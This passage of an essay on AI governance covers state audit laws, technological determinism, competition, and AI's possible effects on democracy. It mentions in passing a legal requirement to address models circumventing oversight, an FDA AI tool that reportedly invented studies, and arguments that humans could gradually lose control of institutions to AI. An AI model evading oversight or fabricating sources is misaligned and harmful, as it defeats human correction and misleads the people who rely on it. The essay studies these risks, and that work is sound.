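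AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not review their own work or have financial ties that would impair their judgment, and the state can remove them from the registry for violations. An earlier version barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individual auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply the day after finishing.

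Illinois went furthest in making audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and describes each deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send the report to the state.

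| | Must developers use a private body? | Who sets the safety requirements? | What happens to a developer that falls short? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes, a licensed regulator of their choice | The regulator, to meet outcomes the government sets | The regulator enforces its rules |
| SB 813 (California) | No | No one; verifiers propose their own methods of assessment | Nothing under the act, though a court may consider an audit |
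| AB 1405 (California) | No, but any auditor must register | No one; auditors follow industry standards where these exist | Nothing under the act; the auditor lists the problems for the company |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, an auditor every year | Largely the developer, in its own safety framework | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws creates a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's sense. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has a safety framework and follows it, but the company chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. This arrangement is a practical response to the pacing problem because a developer can revise its framework in weeks, without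 action by legislators, if it publishes the change and a justification. But the developer can also use this freedom to weaken the framework when a competitor is catching up.

The Illinois penalties are also small. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company the main duties cover. They may still matter if a public finding of non-compliance damages the company's reputation or helps someone suing it.

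*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested a way to make pollution auditors more honest. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

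The American laws forbid some conflicts of interest but still let the audited company pay its auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. California lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would be an obvious improvement, and either state could do this without knowing anything about future AI systems. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because a model's safety is much more difficult to measure than smoke.

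Hadfield and Clark's version has a similar difficulty with rare disasters. A government can compare private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. But suppose one regulator leaves a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another leaves 5%. The first has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second has a 60% chance. So after a decade without a catastrophe, the government would still have little evidence about which licence to withdraw. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped they would supply.

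California's timetable doesn't suggest that using private firms speeds up the legislation itself. SB 813 took almost 19 months from introduction to signature, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The designation criteria may take another 16 months, which would bring the total to almost three years, and most of what the legislature debated will not have become law by then.

### Agencies with powers they can use quickly

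Legislatures can instead set the aims and let a public agency write the details. Agencies have specialist staff and don't need a new majority for every change, but many are still slow. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard. The train crew rule took eight years from the first proposal to the final version. Dickinson calls this ossification. Agencies avoid formal rules because of procedural requirements and the risk of lawsuits, and rely on informal guidance, which is faster but less open to public challenge.

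Whether delegation helps therefore depends on what the agency may do and how quickly. The compute thresholds in AI laws are a good example because they are simple to change and likely to need changing. California and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in July 2026 would take about a fifth as many in January 2028, when Illinois' audits begin. The threshold would still cover the leading developers, who keep using more computing power, but it would miss others whose models had the capabilities that worried legislators in 2026.

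The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that number itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. California and Illinois leave such changes to their legislatures. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). Those recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts on them, although the governor's office lists the yearly review under "responsiveness". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the responsible agency in Illinois also recommends updates, although it can decide which federal safety requirements count as equivalent to the state's.

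An agency with the power to act quickly may not use it in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft model immediately. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the EU had already done so. The law allowed the FAA to act fast enough, and the agency had the information it needed. But the FAA also depended heavily on Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification on its behalf.

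The opposite risk is that an agency uses a quick power too broadly and the restriction outlasts the reason for it. Time limits reduce that risk. Chemists who make illegal drugs can alter a molecule so that it no longer matches the legal definition. Since 1984, the US Attorney General has been able to put a new drug under the strictest controls temporarily. An order now requires 30 days' notice and can last two years, with a possible third. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power on a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, so it no longer had to act against each variant separately. Some scientists objected that the controls made the substances harder to study. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in 2025.

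A similar power for AI might let an agency suspend the release of a model for 90 days if testing showed that it could help people make a biological weapon. The order would lapse unless a court or legislature renewed it. This power fits Collingridge's advice, since a mistaken suspension would cost the developer three months of sales, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. It would work only if the agency could test models before release and had staff who understood the results.

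## How competition limits what a society can refuse

If a country suspends a dangerous AI model for 90 days and a foreign company releases a similar one in the meantime, the country could lose more than the developer's sales. Competition can make a law too damaging to keep, even when a society is free to pass it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a general version of this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a critic's term, which let them dismiss a whole family of claims at once. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he went through several members of the family:

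- People can build political aims into technology. Paris's straight boulevards made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- Technologies gather momentum. Once a city has spread out around the car, it is hard to give it a dense centre where people walk.
- Inventions have consequences that nobody intended, so history may be neither planned nor fixed.
- Over long periods, military and economic competition forces societies toward the arrangements that compete best. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

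Only adaptationism seriously threatens the idea that law is the main lever, because the arrangements it covers include laws.

### Why choice looks smaller over centuries

Close-up studies of an invention usually find people making choices. The makers of early bicycles, for example, had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be. Studies that cover centuries find trends that no one chose, such as faster transport and taller buildings. Dafoe thinks both findings can be right at their own scale. Wars are rare in any one year, so a close-up study will usually miss them, but over several centuries most societies face a stronger neighbour.

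In his account, many groups could ignore a technology until one of them uses it to become richer or better armed. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. He told 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Much of the pressure from competition comes from anticipating defeat, so governments modernise before they lose a war. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. A minister who says a rival leaves the country no choice may be right, or he may be using the rival to justify a policy he already wanted.

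Dafoe's strongest example is Japan, where the pressure came from outside on a known date. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Gunsmiths still made matchlocks, which farmers used to scare off animals, so Dafoe overstates the change when he says that Japan lost the technology. But Japanese weapons fell far behind European ones. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government under the emperor set out to copy Western industry, and by 1905 Japan had beaten Russia in a war.

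Japan's refusal lasted over two centuries, far longer than most policies. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. After 1853, competition forced Japan to adopt modern weapons and industry, but the Japanese still had some choice, including over their laws. They modelled their constitution on Prussia's and their navy on Britain's.

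A second example, Britain's electricity supply, is weaker. Dafoe says that small local power stations suited the country's tradition of local government until the Second World War made them too costly. But Parliament set up the body that built the national grid in 1926, and the grid was running by the mid-1930s. The prospect of cheaper electricity is enough to explain Parliament's decision.

If competition selects among laws as well as machines, laws that make an economy less productive are most at risk. German works councils should be fairly safe, because they protected workers without slowing the purchase of robots. A rule requiring two people on every freight train costs more, though American railways don't compete directly with railways in Asia.

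### The argument that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose. Their argument has three steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist.
2. Nobody can hold back a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.
3. AI that replaces workers entirely will have such advantages.

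Barnett and colleagues support the first step of their argument with examples of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

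These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was essential. But Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry and hope for similar patents, so their discovery doesn't show what would have happened under different institutions. Simultaneous inventions also don't show that different technologies had to arrive in a particular order. Dafoe notes that engineers could in principle have designed the seat belt before the car. People who want a safety device to arrive earlier may only need to change the order by a few years.

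Isolated civilisations are better evidence. After more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes.

For the second step, Barnett and colleagues contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so governments built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They think one generation of restraint on human cloning is only weak evidence against their argument, because cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage.

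Nuclear weapons are an imperfect example of competition limiting what a society can refuse. Preventing their invention would have been very hard once physicists understood fission, but most countries that could have them do without them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, yet only nine do today. Sweden abandoned its programme, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Germany and Japan could probably build them but haven't. Treaties and inspections helped, as did American protection, which gave many allies a substitute for a bomb of their own.

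The essay's other examples include Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on encryption in the 1990s, both of which failed. These were attempts to keep a technology from other countries, so they are weak evidence of whether a country can refuse one for itself.

The third step rests on an example about cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The need for a person similarly limited the possible saving in the Swedish mammogram trial to half. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect AI that assists workers to be a passing stage.

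They are probably right about productivity if robots become cheap and reliable, but competition wouldn't necessarily eliminate every job. A hotel in Ohio doesn't compete with one in Shenzhen, so the United States could require human cleaners and pay for them through higher prices. Requiring human workers would be much harder in chip manufacturing or the army. If enough local services had such rules, though, the whole economy would grow more slowly.

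### How quickly a refusing country would fall behind

Suppose two countries start with equal output. One refuses AI and grows by 2% a year, while the other adopts it and grows by 10%. These invented rates show how a modest annual difference accumulates. The last column gives the share of output the refusing country would need to spend on defence to match the adopter, if the adopter spends 3% of its own output.

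| Years | Output of refuser | Output of adopter | Ratio | Defence share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 110 | 161 | 1.5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 122 | 259 | 2.1 | 6.4% |
| 20 | 149 | 673 | 4.5 | 13.6% |

After 20 years, the refusing country is 49% richer than when it started, and if it had no rivals, its people might be quite content. But to keep up with its rivals, it would need to spend almost 14% of its output on defence.

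The difference in growth rates also affects how long a refusal can last. If one economy grows at 10% a year and another at 2%, the ratio of their sizes doubles about every nine years. At 0.4% and 0.1%, which are closer to growth rates before industrialisation, doubling takes about 230 years. Tokugawa Japan could fall behind slowly for generations, but a country that refused a technology that brought very rapid gains might face the same choice within a decade or two.

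This calculation assumes that the country refuses permanently. A country that delays for one year and then grows at 10% ends up with an economy about 7% smaller than if it had started at once, and it may recover some of that by copying what worked elsewhere. So the arithmetic is much better evidence against permanent refusal than against a short delay. If AI doubled output once instead of raising growth every year, the refuser's economy would stay at half the size of the adopter's.

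Trade could narrow the gap, because the refusing country could buy cheap goods from the adopter and sell it things that AI can't make, such as minerals. Treaties could remove the gap if every serious rival also refused, because all of them would then grow by 2%. Each country would have to trust or verify the others' promises, which is the main difficulty for proposals to slow AI internationally.

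The table also leaves out harm. Suppose the adopter risks a disaster that would permanently destroy half its output. The risk would have to be nearly 15% a year before the adopter's expected growth fell to 2%. If the disaster would hit only the adopter, a smaller risk might persuade a cautious country to refuse. But an engineered pandemic would spread to countries that refused, so they would give up the growth without escaping the harm. Competition is most damaging in such cases, because no country can make itself safe by refusing on its own. Even without a disaster, most of the gain might go to a few owners, and the adopter's citizens could be worse off than their slower-growing neighbours.

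The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have gained more from spreading new technologies across their economies than from inventing them first, and that their success depended on how they adapted their institutions. If he is right, two countries that adopt the same AI could grow at very different rates, and competition would make good domestic institutions more valuable.

### Unused wheels and frozen water

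In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes the claim that societies converge on the same solutions. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used carts. The Incas used llamas to carry goods but not to pull loads. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

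Llamas may have been more useful than wheeled vehicles in the Andes, where Inca roads included flights of steps. If so, the unused wheel shows that people adopt what works locally, which Barnett and colleagues could accept. The wheelbarrow is a stronger example of a cheap and useful invention apparently going unmade for a very long time. China had wheelbarrows by around the second century, but they became common in Europe only about a thousand years later, although Europeans had long had carts. But adopting wheelbarrows slowly didn't expose a kingdom to conquest, so this is weaker evidence about technologies that give armies a large advantage.

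Drago also objects that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if a society does without a technology, determinists can conclude that it was never decisive. The objection is fair unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a quick and overwhelming advantage. For AI, a reasonable test might be whether a country that restricts it loses a given share of its export markets within ten years.

He also notes that Mechanize used the essay to recruit engineers, and he thinks a company that really considered its goal inevitable wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Recruiting doesn't quite contradict the claim of inevitability, because Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is desirable and so have a reason to bring it forward. But this means they accept that people can affect when it happens, which matters a great deal if institutions need years to adapt.

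In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of Barnett and colleagues' determinism and finds it alarming. As evidence that production shapes society, Keller points to farming. Rice needs shared irrigation, while a family can grow wheat alone, and societies that farmed with hoes became less patriarchal than those that relied on heavy ploughs. If technology has such large effects, AI that makes governments less dependent on their citizens' work could do great damage. A change can be inevitable without being good, and Keller notes that Barnett and colleagues give much less space to arguing that the changes they predict will be good.

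Keller also questions their comparison of humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. Water stays in lakes, and ice can remain frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much modern technology because of their customs, but they live in a country whose army protects them and whose people buy their goods. A whole nation that did the same would have no larger country to compete on its behalf.

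*Water Above the Ocean* uses the end of the British Empire to show that an inevitable change can happen in ways that are much better or worse for the people living through it. Keller thinks Britain would have lost its colonies whatever anyone did. But America fought for independence early, Canada and Australia gained theirs gradually, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Delaying a change can also cause deaths, as Keller expects union opposition to self-driving cars to do.

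Other critics of the Mechanize essay emphasise historical accidents. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, his superiors might have ordered a nuclear strike. In a less dramatic case, Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but casting thousands of characters was laborious, and the invention changed Europe much faster than it had changed China.

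A determinist can answer that printing eventually spread everywhere, so accidents affected only how long it took. Both sides seem right about different periods. Petrov's decision did not change which technologies are physically possible, but it may have prevented a war that would have killed many millions. AI policy usually concerns the next decade or two, and over that short a period a delay or an accident can affect most of what people care about.

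### How subsidies made solar power cheap

If people can change when things are invented, they may also be able to change the order in which they are invented. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A protective technology might be a safety device like the seat belt, a countermeasure like a vaccine prepared before an outbreak, or a cleaner substitute. Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples, because governments paid for it long before it could compete with coal and oil.

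Max Roser's *Why Did Renewables Become So Cheap So Fast?* (2020), published by Our World in Data, gives prices adjusted for inflation:

| | Earlier price | Price in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels, per watt | $106 (1976) | $0.38 |
| Electricity from new solar plants, per megawatt-hour | $359 (2009) | $40 |
| Electricity from new coal plants, per megawatt-hour | $111 (2009) | $109 |

In 2009, electricity from a new solar plant cost more than three times as much as electricity from a new coal plant, so few buyers would have chosen it without help. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 provided that help by requiring grid companies to pay about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power for 20 years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. This made solar panels profitable, so homeowners and farmers put them on their roofs. Chinese manufacturers,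 with cheap loans and support from local governments, built large factories to supply them.

Increased production then made panels cheaper. Roser reports that the price fell by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) found that research and development contributed most to the fall between 1980 and 2012, and that economies of scale were almost as important after 2001. They concluded that policies which expanded the market encouraged both.

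By a rough calculation, subsidies could make solar panels competitive about 15 years sooner. If the price of panels must fall by two-thirds for them to compete, and each doubling of capacity cuts the price by 20%, the world needs about five doublings, or 32 times as much capacity. That takes about 25 years if capacity grows by 15% a year, and about ten if subsidies raise growth to 40%. These growth rates are illustrative, although solar capacity did grow by nearly 40% a year in the 2010s.

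Dafoe is sceptical of this kind of story. He told 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate how much early choices affect which technologies succeed, and gave wind and solar among his examples. He is surely right about the 1970s. Panels cost almost 280 times as much in 1976 as in 2019, and later improvements drew on the computer chip industry's experience with silicon. But solar looks like an obvious winner today because of its low cost, which is partly a result of the German law. Cheap solar would probably have arrived without the subsidies, but a decade or more later. Gaining that time mattered a lot because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere.

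Drago overstates how far the change has gone when he writes that renewables produce close to half of all electricity. The energy think tank Ember put their share at about 32% for 2024, and almost half of that came from hydropower, which was competitive long before these subsidies. Solar provided about 7% of all electricity.

He wants an equivalent for AI, which he calls augmentative AI, meaning systems that help people do a task instead of replacing them. He argues that workers will pay for tools that keep them employable. He also argues that very few researchers can advance the most capable systems, so their decisions about what to build matter. He thinks it is important to start while ordinary people still have money to spend.

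Solar could win on price because a kilowatt-hour of solar power runs a fridge just as well as one from coal. Augmentative AI may lack that advantage, because it has to compete with systems that don't need a human at all, and that could get harder as AI improves. Drago himself expects only that people could stay competitive for a long time. A subsidy might extend that period, but governments might have to keep paying it, whereas solar eventually became cheap enough to sell without one.

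Dafoe raises a more general difficulty with changing the order of inventions. Someone has to find two workable paths that others aren't already pursuing and predict which will have better consequences. The German subsidy met these conditions fairly easily, since people already knew that solar panels worked and emitted little carbon. AI research can be harder to classify. Researchers concerned about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models better behaved but also much more useful as products. Dafoe guesses that without any investment in safety, commercial demand might have produced such methods about two years later.

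### Anthropic's changed pledge

Competition between AI companies has already weakened one well-known conditional promise to pause AI development. In September 2023, Anthropic published a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

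The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

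This is good evidence that competition affects what a company is willing to promise, but weaker evidence that competition left Anthropic no choice. Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company was acting on a forecast, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but a forecast about rivals is also a convenient reason to drop a promise that might have become burdensome. Anthropic also says it made its risk thresholds less rigid for a reason unrelated to rivals, which is that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous.

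Anthropic kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Whether such promises can work depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival pauses. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for Anthropic.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic continues | 2 | 1 |

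With these payoffs, Anthropic does best by pausing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. Reliable inspections could be enough to get both companies to pause, because each wants to pause as long as the other does. But if continuing while the rival paused were worth 4 instead of 2, Anthropic would do better by continuing whatever the rival did. A conditional promise to pause would then be worth little without a penalty for breaking it.

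Governments can impose such penalties on companies under their jurisdiction, but no authority can reliably impose them on the governments of powerful countries. The policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers. AI companies resemble nineteenth-century mill owners in this respect. An owner who shortened the working day alone risked losing business to other British mills. Parliament largely removed that risk by limiting hours for all of them, though foreign mills still competed. Similarly, an American law could stop Anthropic's domestic rivals from overtaking it during a pause, but it couldn't make a developer in China stop too.

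## How technology changes the institutions that govern it

An American law to stop AI developers from racing each other would need voters who demanded it, legislators who feared losing those voters, and officials who could enforce it. These people have power partly because governments need workers to tax, soldiers to obey orders, and staff who understand their cases. If AI changes those needs, it also affects who makes the law and how well they enforce it, so law is not an independent lever. This objection is separate from the one about rivalry between states, which limits the laws a country can safely pass.

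Some writers expect AI to remove ordinary people's bargaining power. Others expect it to damage courts, agencies and universities from within, even if nobody tries to seize power.

### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who governed much of Western Europe gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the wealthy did so because refusing had become dangerous.

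As an invented example, suppose an elite would lose 20 under democracy, mostly through higher taxes. Refusing democracy brings a 50% chance of unrest, in which they would lose 60, so the expected loss from refusing is 30 and they concede. If automated policing then cuts the chance of unrest to 20%, the expected loss falls to 12 and they refuse. With these losses, the elite share power only if the chance of unrest is above one in three. If automation concentrated wealth and raised their loss under democracy to 40, they would refuse even at the original 50%.

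The elite might prefer to offer a smaller concession than the vote, such as a promise of lower taxes on bread. Acemoglu and Robinson think such promises often fail because a crowd can threaten a government only temporarily, such as after a bad harvest or a lost war. Once people go home, the elite can take the concession back. The vote is more credible because it also gives poorer people a say over next year's taxes. Rulers in Acemoglu's frontier model had the same problem when they could not credibly promise to limit what they seized.

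Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the Swing riots, in which farm workers burned barns and smashed threshing machines, were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. But fear of revolution can't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody expected them to revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then compete by offering sewers and clean water instead of favours to a few.

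Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews this research and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers, and notes that most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars. His main evidence against the fear of revolt is that countries where citizens own more guns are not more democratic. This evidence is thin, because people don't need guns to strike or protest. He also concentrates on transitions that rulers led and sets revolutions aside, which makes the threat of revolution harder to assess.

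This disagreement matters more for history than for AI, because automation could make soldiers and skilled workers less necessary and crowds less dangerous. The exception is Lizzeri and Persico's explanation, under which an elite that wants good public services has a reason to keep democracy even if it needs nobody's labour.

### Garfinkel's case that democracy may not last

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to consider the future of democracy. He begins by noting that states have existed for about 5,000 years, and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last 200. Trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse, as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe did.

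He then asks why democracy spread when it did. Landowners had much to fear from voters, because voters could easily divide up an estate and its owner could not move it. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from public schools, and they had more to lose from unrest because a stoppage at one firm delayed its customers.

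Full automation would reverse most of this. If machines did the work and the fighting, nobody could strike or refuse conscription. Most people might live on welfare payments, and elites would gain nothing from educating them. Wealth would also have no visible connection to merit, so voters might demand more radical redistribution. Garfinkel gives a roughly four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy in a thousand years than today, assuming people and states still exist.

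The historical record barely supports that number. Garfinkel doesn't count how often two-century trends reverse, and he acknowledges that Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer. Thousands of years of farming states are also weak evidence about industrial ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on the economic theory, which he admits is very hard to confirm.

The theory needs an extra assumption in countries that are already democratic. Acemoglu and Robinson describe an elite that holds power at the start and decides whether to share it, but in a democracy an elected government commands the army and police. Automated policing would protect the rich from voters only if the rich controlled that government or had forces of their own. A more direct danger is that people already in office refuse to leave. At present they need thousands of others to obey them. During the Soviet coup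 attempt of August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders who held the command codes for automated forces would not need that obedience.

### Boix on rich and poor countries

Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, is less pessimistic about rich democracies. On the account that Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, gives, people accept democracy when they would rather risk losing an election than pay the cost of imposing a dictatorship. AI affects that choice in several ways:

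| Condition | Likely effect of AI | Consequence for democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average income | Rises in rich countries, stays flat or falls in poor ones | Safer in rich countries, more fragile in poor ones |
| Inequality | Rises | More fragile, because the rich fear redistribution |
| Mobility of assets | Rises | Safer, because owners can escape high taxes |
| Cost of repression | Falls, especially for governments that are already authoritarian | More fragile |

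He thinks the most probable outcome is "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers. The main conflict would then set owners and skilled workers against everyone else. Under full automation, skilled workers would lose too. Robots would also remove poor countries' advantage of cheap labour, and companies could move their factories back near their richest customers. Countries that have not yet industrialised might never do so.

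Boix thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries because of their record. Of the 69 cases he counts between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship, half happened at incomes below $2,500 per person, a third between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. He also expects elections to correct some of the damage, since politicians who ignore harm to most voters tend to lose office.

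In an earlier study with a lower income threshold, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) counted a combined 736 years of democracy in richer countries without a collapse. That record is still statistically compatible with a risk of collapse of up to about 0.4% a year for each country, or 18% over 50 years. Von Knebel also cites research which found that economic development made democratic decline less likely to begin but gave no protection once it had begun.

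More importantly, the countries in this record mostly became rich by employing their citizens. If income protects democracy because it comes with a large, well-paid workforce, income from automation may not protect it. The Gulf states became rich from oil and remain authoritarian.

Elected officials may also become less responsive to most voters if AI owners fund their campaigns. According to Boix, the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. He adds that AI firms with few employees would have little reason to support the public spending on health and education that businesses once found useful.

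He does see one new source of leverage. Opponents of a government that can break up any protest might attack its AI systems instead. In the earlier example, if the elite would lose 120 rather than 60 from sabotage of an automated economy, even a 20% chance of sabotage would make them concede.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over their institutions even if no elite plots to take it from them. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, create, vote and fight. Competition gives each firm and agency a reason to replace people with AI when AI is cheaper or better. As institutions come to depend less on people, they become less responsive to them. For example, a government funded by taxes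 on AI companies has little reason to represent its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of control in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written culture can make those laws popular. People might permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever rebels. Even the rich might hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

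The argument depends heavily on the idea that institutions support people because people are useful to them. Governments already pay pensions to retired people and care for people who will never be able to work, though neither group is useful in this sense. But pensioners vote, and workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. Supporting a minority who don't work is also easier than supporting everyone. Another objection is that citizens might use AI to watch officials and organise against them. To rule this out, Kulveit and colleagues need to assume that the best AI systems will mainly serve organisations, or that people will fail to coordinate even with good advice.

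Oil-rich states offer the closest existing test, since they can fund themselves without taxing much labour. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it still taxes a large workforce. These cases suggest that a country may keep its strong institutions if it has them before the new income arrives.

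### Damage from within

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their argument doesn't depend on bargaining power. They use "institutions" mainly to mean the norms and values of a field such as law or education, rather than rules backed by enforcement.

They describe three kinds of damage. Staff who hand their tasks to AI lose skill, and newcomers never acquire it. Choices that people used to debate become hidden in software, where nobody can contest them. People also deal with each other less, so they lose trust and the habit of settling disagreements. In time the institution stops adapting, and the public no longer sees it as legitimate.

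The best example is a taxpayer who learns that she owes $100,000 because an AI system found unpaid tax, but the tax office can't say how, so she has nothing to argue against. This is a persuasive argument against unexplained decisions, but a much weaker one against software that identifies a particular missing payment and lets her dispute it.

Most of Hartzog and Silbey's evidence consists of individual incidents. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. An AI tool at the Food and Drug Administration reportedly invented studies. In a survey of people who had received useless AI-generated work from a colleague, 42% then considered the colleague less trustworthy. But the administration might have cut staff even without AI, and people probably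 also lose trust in colleagues who send them bad work made without AI. Hartzog and Silbey don't compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't.

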